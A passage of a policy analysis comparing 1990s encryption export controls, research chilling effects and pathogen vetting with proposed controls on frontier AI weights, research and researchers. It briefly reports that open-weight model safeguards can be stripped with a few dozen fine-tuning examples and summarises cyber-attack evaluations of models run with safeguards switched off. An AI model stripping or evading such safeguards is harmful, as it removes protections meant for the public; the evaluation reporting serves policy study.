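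The US Customs Service took an interest in Zimmermann soon after PGP 2.0 appeared. The criminal investigation concerned the unlicensed export of a munition. He maintained throughout that he had not put the software on the Internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) writes that he had wanted PGP to reach people who needed protection from their own governments, but had to keep quiet about this because saying so would have helped a prosecutor prove intent.

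Prosecutors dropped the case against Zimmermann on January 11, 1996, after about three years. They gave no reasons and warned against drawing conclusions about policy. The case therefore ended without settling whether posting a program on Usenet was an illegal export. Zimmermann believes the investigation made PGP more popular. He is not a neutral judge, but the threat of prosecution clearly didn't stop the program from spreading.

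The NSA may have worried more about the program's published source code than about the program itself. Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the agency, told Zimmermann in 2004 that the NSA had been particularly concerned about the code because it could teach many people to write their own strong encryption software.

### Exporting a program as a book

Printed code was much easier to export than code on a disk. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. *Declaration of Robert V. Prior* describes how Prior, the book's editor, sent proofs to the State Department on January 24, asked for a ruling, and telephoned every week or two. On June 6 he still had no answer, and MIT Press shipped the book to customers in Europe, Israel, Australia and Japan anyway.

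That same day, a State Department official told Prior that the Commerce Department considered the PGP book generally available to the public. The official also said informally that the NSA wanted it controlled, but would not confirm this in writing. The State Department had cleared Karn's request about *Applied Cryptography* in less than three weeks, but it never ruled on the PGP book, which sold out two printings.

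By September 1995 Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, was turning the book back into software. He explains in *new source of PGP sourcecode* (1995) that he scanned the pages and used character recognition to recover the code.

Zimmermann's company, PGP Inc., published the source code of version 5.0 in mid-June 1997. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that it filled 12 volumes and 6,000 pages. Activists led by Ståle Schumacher bought a set and took it to Norway to scan. About 80 volunteers checked the scanned text for errors, according to *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997). That message, dated August 13, describes the program as already working, so the legal route took two months at most. An apparently illegal copy reached a server in the Netherlands even sooner.

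The work then became much easier. For version 5.5, Schumacher and one colleague, Teun Nijssen, did all the scanning and proofreading themselves. Camphausen learned this when he asked them how they had finished so quickly (*Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*, 1998).

Other companies avoided the rules by moving the work abroad. C2Net, an American software company, had a team outside the United States write its encryption, so it had nothing to export. C2Net's founder, quoted on the blog Financial Cryptography (2008), recalled that most companies instead chose "to sell broken products to their overseas customers".

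### Counting foreign encryption products

Researchers at George Washington University and a security company tried to measure how much encryption was available outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated a survey that had run from 1993 to 1997. The researchers posted requests for information to newsgroups and mailing lists and read trade magazines and buyers' guides, but they found most of the new products by searching the web.

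| What they counted | Result in May 1999 |
|---|---|
| Foreign encryption products | 805, up from 656 in December 1997 |
| Countries making them | 35, up from 29 |
| Products with strong algorithms | At least 167 |
| Foreign companies making or distributing encryption products | 512, in at least 67 countries |

Britain made the most products, 139, followed by Germany with 104. The researchers counted an algorithm as strong if it supported keys longer than the 56 bits used by DES. One such algorithm, IDEA from Switzerland, used a 128-bit key and appeared in at least 54 products. During the survey, the security company bought or downloaded many foreign products, which the researchers judged to be, on average, about as good as American ones.

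The survey had conflicts of interest. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned for looser export rules, paid for part of it, and two of its five authors worked for Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company (Fisher 2003, *A New Era for PGP*). Still, the report listed every product in an appendix, so a skeptical official could check the count.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers counted products, not users, so a program with ten customers counted as much as one with ten million. Only about a fifth of the products definitely used strong algorithms. Some of the growth in the count came from better searching. For example, Mexico's count rose from one product to six because the researchers discovered a single company with five.

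Hoffman and colleagues also summarize a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that American software still dominated world markets. Both findings can be true, because strong foreign encryption was easy to find by 1999 but many people abroad still used American software with weak encryption.

### The weak versions outlived the rules

The controls had their clearest effect on web browsers. Netscape already had a browser with 128-bit encryption, but the export rules kept it from most customers abroad.

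Even there, foreign companies found a way around the limit. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks software that added 128-bit encryption to their customers' connections. By 1998 it had half the European market for Internet banking, according to a government advisory committee whose report Hoffman and colleagues reprint. The software covered only the connection to the bank, so people using the same browser on other websites often still lacked strong encryption.

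The weak encryption also left a security problem that lasted long after the rules changed. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers agree on how to encrypt their messages. To comply with the export rules, the web's security protocols included "export-grade" options, which limited the numbers used to exchange keys to 512 bits. A 512-bit limit was much weaker than it sounds. Public-key systems need far longer keys than the ones in Crowell's calculations, because an attacker can use mathematics to work out the private key from the public one.

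In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening request so that the website offered an export-grade key. Because of programming errors, many browsers accepted the weak key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the messages.

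Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the Internet and found that 36.7% of secure servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade encryption. A week after the vulnerability was announced, the affected websites included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

A related attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. It affected the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had invented, in which both computers calculate with the same large prime number. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable. About 92% of these used one of two 512-bit primes. After a week of calculations for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

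These figures count exposed servers, not victims of data theft. *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) concluded that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the regulations before engineers designed the protocol. The rules deserve much of the blame, because without them nobody would have had a reason to add the weak option. But programmers also made mistakes, and website operators left the option on for 15 years after they stopped needing it.

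### Was the delay a success?

Officials wanted only to delay the widespread use of strong encryption, and by that standard the controls had some success. A determined person could get PGP in the 1990s, but most people, including some whose messages interested the NSA, used whatever came with their software.

But the people with the most to hide had the strongest reason to install better encryption. Everyone else, including Americans, kept the weak encryption, which made their bank details and business secrets easier to steal. Nobody outside the government can weigh this harm against the benefit, because the NSA has not published what it learned from weakly encrypted messages.

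The controls may also get too much credit for the delay. Inman thought demand for strong encryption outside governments had been low for years. In June 2001, more than a year after the Commerce Department lifted most of the restrictions, Zimmermann still described PGP as "just about the only way anyone encrypts their email". If export law had been the main obstacle, the big software companies would probably have made email encryption routine soon after the law changed.

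The controls therefore probably delayed strong encryption by several years in browsers and by much less in email. The delay was a real but limited success for the NSA, and it left the public with weaker security.

### Published ideas

AI can spread despite controls in at least four ways. Researchers can publish their ideas, someone can copy a model's weights, foreign developers can build a similar model, and researchers can take their knowledge to another company or country. A rule that works well against one of these may not affect another.

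Ideas are the hardest to contain. People carried PGP's source code across the Atlantic in print even though it filled 6,000 pages, and a new method for training AI might fill only ten. A license or a prepublication review could delay a researcher's first paper, but monitoring the researcher cannot undo its publication.

Companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a publication rule would affect universities most, where the constitutional objections are also strongest. The rule would not apply to foreign researchers, who could realistically discover the same methods on their own. Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each found weaknesses in encryption at about the same time, and a foreign company may soon do the same.

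### Copied weights

Controls on individuals have the best chance of protecting weights that a company has not released. Relatively few employees need to copy the complete weights file, so a company can vet them and log what they do. This would not stop every theft by an insider or a foreign intelligence service, but it would make theft harder to commit and easier to detect.

Checks on employees would do little to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The developer doesn't need the original weights and can collect the answers as an ordinary customer, so preventing distillation requires checks on customers.

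After a company releases a model's weights, copying is effectively impossible to control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. It also cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that people can remove a model's safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples. A license requirement could help only before the release.

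However, a copied frontier model is not easy to run. PGP worked on a home computer, but Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, contains 2.8 trillion numbers. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. A company or government could afford that hardware, but most individuals would have to rent it or use a smaller model. Scarce computing power therefore slows the use of large models even after their weights are public.

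### Foreign development

An American license has no direct effect on a company in Beijing. How much this matters depends on how far behind that company is, and the estimates vary.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a closed model first reached a similar score. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026. In October it estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

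Some estimates are longer. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results may be more reliable. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* put the historical gap at 6 to 18 months.

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. American companies may therefore be further ahead than they appear, though Chinese companies can hold models back too.

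A single number also hides large differences between tasks. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining full control of a program through a recent flaw | 0 of 41 flaws | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
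| Completing the whole attack | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The testers switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have found those models less capable. The results still help in judging what Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* had argued a month earlier, that progress in open-weight models had made it pointless to debate restricting Anthropic's model. In July, at least, the best closed models could still do things that Kimi K3 could not. But Kimi K3 had completed the simulated attack once, so their advantage was already shrinking.

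Chip controls are the main way to slow foreign developers directly. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 because it did not have enough computing power. Moonshot still planned to release the weights, which would let other organizations run the model on their own chips. A chip shortage can therefore limit a company's own service without limiting the spread of its model.

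Smuggling also weakens the controls. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months before the US Justice Department broke it up in 2025. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, that would buy about 5,000 H100s. These chips could complete 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, in seven or eight months if they ran at the full speed that MIRI's team assumes, though a real training run would take longer.

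MIRI's technical governance team is more optimistic about chip controls because so few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed for the smallest circuits. The team argues that if China joined the United States and its allies in a treaty, no country outside the treaty could produce competitive hardware. This is plausible, but without China's agreement, the country with the strongest open-weight models would remain outside the controls.

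### People who move

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, even if their company stops them from taking files. They remember which methods worked and, just as usefully, which expensive experiments failed.

Within the United States, employees routinely take knowledge with them when they change companies, and this is mostly legal. California, where many frontier companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. A licensing system could record where people worked, and security clearances could bind them to secrecy after they left, but neither would reveal what former colleagues discussed in private.

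MIRI's team worries more about researchers moving to other countries, because even a few leading ones could make a big difference to a foreign program. Under the team's treaty, researchers would have to obey the restrictions wherever they lived and could face arrest for banned work. The team would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from traveling to hostile countries.

The threat of arrest would deter researchers who wanted to return home or travel freely, but it would have much less effect on those who planned to stay in a country that refused to extradite them. The team's plan to support displaced researchers avoids this problem, although a foreign government could offer them more.

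Vetting can also drive away the people it is meant to control. In 1950 American officials revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because they suspected he was a communist. They then prevented him from leaving for about five years, partly so that his knowledge would become outdated. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile development. A strict clearance rule for AI could similarly drive away foreign researchers by ending their careers in the United States while leaving them free to work elsewhere.

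### How much time would a control buy?

Suppose an American company develops a dangerous capability and the government keeps it secret. The secrecy stops being useful when a rival develops the same capability and releases it. If the rival is *L* months behind and keeps working at the same speed, the control delays the capability's spread by *L* months.

A more realistic estimate accounts for slowdowns and leaks. If a control also slows the rival to a fraction *s* of its former speed, for example by limiting its chips, the delay grows to *L* ÷ *s*. There is also some probability *p* that the secret leaks immediately, which reduces the average delay to (1 − *p*) × *L*. The table uses a slowdown of one quarter (*s* = 0.75) and a one-in-three chance of a leak.

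| How far behind the rival is | No leak, rival keeps its speed | No leak, rival slows by a quarter | One-in-three chance of an immediate leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 9.3 months | 4.7 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 32 months | 16 months |

Raschka measured an overall lag of about three months, and seven months is the upper end of Epoch AI's October estimate for cybersecurity. No current estimate supports the 24-month row, which shows what might be possible if the strongest rivals joined a treaty and only weaker ones remained outside.

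The delay could be shorter than the one in the table. Once people know something is possible, they may put more effort into it and avoid some dead ends. A company that stops its own research also loses some of its lead. A two-month pause would shrink leads of 3, 7 and 24 months to 1, 5 and 22 if rivals kept working.

A few months can be valuable if people use them to fix something. Soon after the FREAK announcement, the share of trusted servers that accepted export-grade encryption fell from 36.7% to 6.5%, but among the million most popular domains it fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. In 2016, a year after Logjam, David Adrian told the security news site Threatpost that about 1% of servers still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Three months may be enough for most people to update a browser, but replacing the encryption in every bank and government office takes years.

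By the same arithmetic, the encryption controls should have delayed the spread of strong encryption very little, because foreign programmers already had strong algorithms and could write their own programs. The controls caused a delay because people habitually used the encryption that American companies built into popular software.

AI companies have less of this advantage because customers can switch models easily. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tried Moonshot's new model on the day it became available by entering its web address in a tool he already used for other AI services. The model scored higher than every American model he listed except Claude Opus 5.5, and cost half as much.

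## How much research do such controls discourage?

Controls on research discourage some lawful work, but it is hard to establish how much. For encryption, the evidence is mostly what researchers and companies said about their own decisions. Biology and medicine have better numbers. After the government began vetting people who handle dangerous pathogens, the cost of each published paper increased severalfold, although more people published. After the government investigated American scientists' ties to China, scientists with Chinese coauthors published about 2% fewer papers than similar colleagues, and their work received about 10% fewer citations.

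### Why the losses are hard to measure

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear punishment, scrutiny or delay. A researcher might drop a topic, turn down a grant, cut a section from a paper or never enter the field. These decisions usually leave no record, so measuring the loss means estimating what people would have done without the control.

The obvious way to find out is to ask researchers, but their answers are hard to check. The legal scholar Daniel Solove noted that if courts took people at their word, anyone could establish a chilling effect by claiming one, but that better proof is often impossible to get. Frederick Schauer, who wrote an early classic account of chilling effects in 1978, called the theory's assumptions about behavior "most likely unprovable", as Penney recounts in *Chilling Effects* (2016).

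People also leave fields for reasons unrelated to controls. A cryptographer who joined a bank in 1985 may have disliked the export rules and also wanted a better salary. Controls may have discouraged research even in a field that grew, since it might have grown faster without them.

The better studies compare the change in affected researchers' output with the change among similar researchers whom the control did not affect. If the first group's output fell by 10% while the second group's rose by 5%, the estimated loss is 15 percentage points. This method works only if both groups' output would have changed by the same percentage without the control.

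### What cryptographers and companies reported

There is no good comparison of this kind for encryption. The most convincing testimony comes from people who named something specific they did not do. Two Stanford students did not present their papers after Meyer's letter, Adleman did not want the NSA's money, and Junger kept his course's encryption programs off his website.

Such cases prove that the controls discouraged some people, but not how many. Researchers who quietly chose another subject had no reason to testify, and those who sued the government had an incentive to stress the harm. The field still grew under the controls, though perhaps more slowly than it would have without them. Cryptographers began holding an annual conference in California in 1981 and soon formed an international association.

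Some people kept working but lost time. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T, described in 1995 how he got a license to take an encrypting telephone on a trip abroad, then had trouble finding customs officers who knew how to process it.

Products that companies developed abroad to avoid the rules, as C2Net did, are easier to trace. RSA Data Security, founded by the inventors of RSA, opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 and hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two programmers there who had written a popular free encryption library. OpenBSD, a free operating system run from Canada, advertised for non-American cryptographers.

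In these cases the controls discouraged Americans from doing the work but did not prevent it from being done. Foreign customers still got strong encryption, so the NSA gained little or nothing, and the United States lost the jobs and expertise.

### Vetting scientists who handle dangerous pathogens

Among controls whose effects have been measured, the US select agent program is the closest parallel to vetting AI researchers. It controls access to pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin. The program began after Larry Wayne Harris, who had ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria by mail in 1995. At first the rules covered only laboratories that shipped or received the listed agents. After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001 and killed five people, Congress extended the rules to everyone who possessed the agents and required checks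 on individuals.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains how a scientist gets approval:

1. An official at the laboratory decides that the scientist has a legitimate need to handle the agent, and submits a request.
2. The scientist fills in an FBI form and provides fingerprints.
3. The FBI checks whether the law bars the scientist. The bars include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use and a dishonorable discharge from the military. Citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism are also barred unless they have green cards.
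4. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department grants or refuses access.
5. Approval lasts for up to three years. A scientist who is refused has 180 days to appeal, but cannot handle the agents in the meantime.

Foreign scientists must be in the United States before the check can begin, so a laboratory cannot clear them before they move. But the scientists do not need citizenship, which a security clearance normally requires. Laboratories with the most dangerous agents must also assess whether staff are suitable, both before and after they get access.

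The Federal Select Agent Program refuses very few people. In 2024 it had 8,902 active approvals and denied access to 18 people. Approvals last up to three years, so perhaps a third of the 8,902 were new or renewed that year, which would put the refusal rate at about 0.6%. Any large loss of research must therefore come from the burden of complying or from people who never apply.

In 2010, M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of how the laws of 2001 and 2002 had affected research. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the number of papers for every million dollars of federal research funding:

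| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper rose too, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. If the same general causes raised costs for all three, dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves a 3.7-fold increase for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

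Even these smaller figures may overstate the rules' effect. The researchers acknowledged that they could not match the funding to specific papers, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010). Morse adds that they did not consider what kind of research was funded. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories cost far more than work with a harmless strain. The government also increased its spending sharply after the anthrax letters, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money often produces fewer papers per dollar for a while. Morse worked for the CDC and had co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, so he had some stake in defending them, but these objections are reasonable.

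The field grew by other measures. Scientists published more papers on both Ebola and anthrax each year, more institutions took part, and new researchers joined. But more of these newcomers later left, a pattern that Dias and colleagues did not find among *Klebsiella* researchers. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased in Ebola research but decreased in anthrax research that did not use live, dangerous bacteria. The decrease is surprising because that work posed the least risk of theft or misuse.

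Survey evidence from scientists is also mixed. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents rated the background check as the most effective part of the system. Many also worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. These surveys covered people working in the field, so they probably missed many who had left it.

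The select agent program therefore offers little support for the fear that vetting will drive nearly all researchers out of a field. It suggests that a government may have to pay much more for the same amount of research. Frontier AI companies could probably afford the added cost more easily than universities.

### Investigating scientists with ties to China

From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program to stop the theft of American technology and trade secrets. Some of its cases were against academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese funding. Several of these cases collapsed. In January 2022, for example, prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer.

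Xie, Lin and colleagues, in *Caught in the crossfire*, studied how the program affected scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. Between December 2021 and March 2022 they surveyed 1,304 of them online. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from a Stanford research center, reports the main results:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42% were afraid to conduct research.
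- 65% worried about collaborating with China.
- 61% had considered leaving the United States.
- 45% of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.

Among the 445 who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. This matters for any licensing system, because a license also requires forms, and people with nothing to hide can still be afraid of breaking a rule.

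The survey did not use a random sample, so frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer. It also cannot isolate the effect of the investigations. When respondents explained why they felt unsafe, 67% chose government investigations, but 65% chose anti-Asian hate and violence, which was a serious concern during the pandemic.

Xie and colleagues also used publication records to count scientists with Chinese surnames who started their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. The number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and SCCEI puts the increase after 2018 at 75%. But departures had been rising before the China Initiative, and China was attracting scientists with money and prestige. The figures support the view that the investigations pushed some scientists out, but they don't show how many.

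A study of a related campaign gives a better estimate. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign funding. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) identified 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014, and compared them with 78,086 who had worked with people in other foreign countries but not in China.

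After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese coauthors published 2.1% fewer papers in the main medical database relative to the comparison group. Citations to their papers fell 10.1%. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic. The gap was larger for Asian scientists and in fields that depended more on NIH money and Chinese collaborators.

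The drop in citations may overstate the loss of good research. Scientists often cite people they know, so a paper with no Chinese coauthor may attract fewer Chinese citations even if it is just as good. The pandemic could also have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries in 2020 and 2021. But joint projects take years to produce papers, so much of the damage may have come after the study ended.

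By July 2021, disclosed NIH cases had involved 214 scientists. The study's affected group was about 164 times as large, so people who lost their grants or jobs cannot account for all of the measured decline. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists. Some said they had lost funding, others said they had lost access to Chinese students, and several said they had become reluctant to start new projects with people in China. A government that investigates a few hundred AI researchers could likewise change the plans of thousands.

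The results also suggest caution about surveys of intentions. The share of scientists who told Xie and colleagues they had considered leaving was far larger than the drop in papers that Jia and colleagues measured. The studies covered different groups, but people often consider leaving a job or a country and then stay.

### What people stopped reading after the Snowden leaks

People may also change what they read if they think the government is watching. Penney tested whether Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance, which began in June 2013, discouraged people from reading Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects.

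He took 48 articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The average fell from about 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterward, a drop of about 19%.

Penney then used a statistical model to separate the sudden change from the longer trend. He left out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had caused enormous spikes in its readership. Views of the other 47 articles fell immediately by just under 25%. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the leaks, and afterward they fell by about 26,000 a month.

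Penney calculated that Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its readers in June 2013. Subtracting this leaves a drop of roughly 10 percentage points for the terrorism articles, which is still substantial but much smaller than the headline figure. The evidence for a lasting decline is weaker, since Penney found no significant change in the trend when he included the Hamas article. He also could not tell whether people had found the same information elsewhere.

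Reading an encyclopedia is different from doing research, so the 10 points are not a forecast for AI laboratories. But the readers had only learned that the government might be watching. They had received no warning letter and needed nobody's permission. Logging what AI researchers ask unreleased models, as some have proposed, could similarly make them avoid questions about weapons or hacking that they need to ask to make a model safer.

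### The 2013 rules on intrusion software

Computer security researchers had their own dispute over export controls. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control technology related to "intrusion software", which gets around a computer's defenses to take data or run an attacker's instructions. Ruohonen and Kimppa trace these controls to reports that oppressive governments were using surveillance technology against their citizens.

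The wording applied to far more than companies selling spyware. Researchers often prove that a program has a security flaw by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The controls covered technology for developing intrusion software, which could include the details of how an exploit works. A researcher might therefore need an export license to privately explain a flaw to a foreign software company so that it could fix the problem.

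When the Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in 2015, the security industry protested. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. That was a prediction from a company with an interest in defeating the proposal, but some people had already changed their behavior.

Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that paid researchers to reveal flaws so that manufacturers could fix them. The organizer blamed the difficulty of complying with the export rules. Grant Willcox, a student in Britain, held back part of his dissertation on defeating a Microsoft security tool, partly because of the Wassenaar rules. The rules may have allowed him to publish it, since they exempt information in the public domain.

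The Commerce Department did not put its 2015 proposal into effect. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technical information shared to report flaws or respond to attacks, and the United States adopted rules with these exemptions in 2021. There is no reliable count of the research that people abandoned in the meantime. The exemptions corrected a specific mistake in the controls, which had described the dangerous technology in terms that also covered the work of defending against it. Rules on AI research could easily repeat this mistake, since people who test a model's safeguards use many of the same methods as people who want to break them.

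### Early signs in AI

So far, there is much more evidence that AI researchers are worried than that they have abandoned work. Just Security cites a report in *The Information* that the June 2026 directive revived fears across the industry of a crackdown on foreign staff. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected.

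Such controls could affect many researchers. According to Just Security, 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. But this figure measures how much the field depends on Chinese-educated researchers, not how many plan to leave. Anthropic's foreign employees regained access within weeks. Six months is also too short for most career changes to appear in publication records.

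The reported pause in code-breaking research is easier to interpret, because it stopped particular projects at the government's request. Cryptographers' objections are mostly forecasts about where the research will go next. If the pause ends soon, it may delay research by only a few months. The loss would be larger if young cryptographers avoided the subject because they expected the government to restrict their results.

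AI companies have also become more secretive without a government order. In 2023 OpenAI left the model's size, training data and methods out of its report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal reviews and was holding back some "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

Commercial secrecy and private investment complicate any attempt to measure the effect of new controls. If companies publish fewer papers after a licensing law takes effect, they may be protecting their methods from competitors rather than responding to the law. Heavy private investment could also hide a control's effect by keeping the total number of AI papers rising while the control drove people out of one small, important subject. Similarly, federal money expanded anthrax research even as each paper became more expensive.

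Jia and colleagues' method would work for universities. Someone could compare American AI researchers who had Chinese coauthors before June 2026 with those who had coauthors in other countries. The method would work poorly for frontier companies because so much of their research is never made public.

### When discouraging research is the purpose

Supporters of controls can reply that some research ought to stop, so not every lost paper should count as damage. If a control leads a cryptographer to give up looking for a way to break bank encryption that the banks can't yet replace, it has worked. MIRI's team would say the same of a control that led a professor to abandon work on a cheaper way to train general-purpose AI.

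This is a fair reply, but it covers only the research that a control was meant to stop. It does not justify losing a safer version of the same work, or losing a scientist because of ancestry. *Pandora's Box* quotes the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledging that some government actions had "unintended consequences" for Asian American and Asian researchers. The cost of anthrax research also rose, and any part of that rise caused by the rules was probably unintended, because the government was paying for much of the research to improve its defenses.

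To distinguish intended from unintended losses of research, a government would first have to state which research it wanted to discourage. Otherwise, officials could later claim that any loss was intended. Researchers could then compare the restricted subject with safer, related work. If papers on attacking encryption declined while papers on designing better encryption did not, the control would be reasonably well aimed. If both declined, it would be discouraging useful work as well.

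Knowing who stopped would also help, because when people doing similar work respond differently according to their nationality or ethnicity, the danger of the research cannot explain the difference. An agency could count the people who abandon applications and commission confidential interviews with some of them. We can learn very little from refusal rates alone, as the 18 refusals in the select agent program suggest.

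The work might also continue in another country, as C2Net's did. An AI control that drove a dangerous project abroad would have drawbacks and no matching benefit, even if it looked successful in American publication records.

The benefits of a control are as hard to observe as the research it discourages. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories reported no thefts of select agents, and investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments, according to Morse. That is a good record, but nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules. An AI agency would face the same uncertainty, so it would need to start collecting figures on research, staff departures and security incidents before its rules took effect.

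## Why were the encryption controls relaxed, and what remained?

The Clinton administration relaxed the encryption controls in steps between 1996 and 2000, mainly because businesses and the government had come to depend on strong commercial encryption. Industry lobbying and a bill moving through the House made further delay risky for officials who wanted to keep some control. Lawsuits, foreign competition and Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign probably mattered less. Officials dropped most of the licensing requirements but kept product reviews, reports and notices. Some of the same pressures now work against AI controls, although Congress and the leading AI companies are more open to regulation than their counterparts in the 1990s.

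### The Clipper chip

Before it relaxed the controls, the administration offered Americans strong encryption that the government could unlock. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), issued on April 16, announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Manufacturers could choose whether to use it. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would hold a copy of each chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could listen to a suspect's calls.

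Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains how a wiretap was meant to work:

1. At the start of each call, the chip sent a copy of the key for that call, locked with the chip's own key.
2. Investigators recorded the call and the locked copy. A key common to all Clipper chips gave them the chip's serial number.
3. They sent the serial number to two escrow agencies. Each agency held one part of the chip's own key, which was useless without the other part.
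4. Investigators combined the two parts, unlocked the key for the call and decrypted the conversation.

AT&T had already announced a telephone encryption device without escrow. The government persuaded the company to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original version. No other company made a full product based on the system.

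Blaze, who worked for AT&T's research laboratory, experimented with related hardware that the NSA had lent him. In April 1994, he wrote a paper showing that users could defeat the escrow feature and still communicate securely with ordinary Clipper devices. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, responded in June, maintaining that the system met its "basic design objective" and pointing out that nobody had to use it (NIST 1994).

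The finding embarrassed the government, but the public had already turned against Clipper. The advocacy group VTW (1995) quotes a NIST official as saying that two of the 320 comments the agency had received on the plan were supportive. The administration went ahead anyway, and in February 1994 the White House (1994) announced that the Commerce Department had approved the system as a voluntary federal standard.

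A month later, a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans found that two-thirds thought the privacy of phone calls was more important than preserving police wiretaps. After the pollsters described the Clipper chip, 80% opposed it. McCandlish (1994) circulated this result to campaigners in *80% of even the NONnet public oppose Clipper*. Few people would have known about the chip beforehand, so the 80% figure depends partly on how the pollsters described it, and the two-thirds figure is better evidence of what people already thought.

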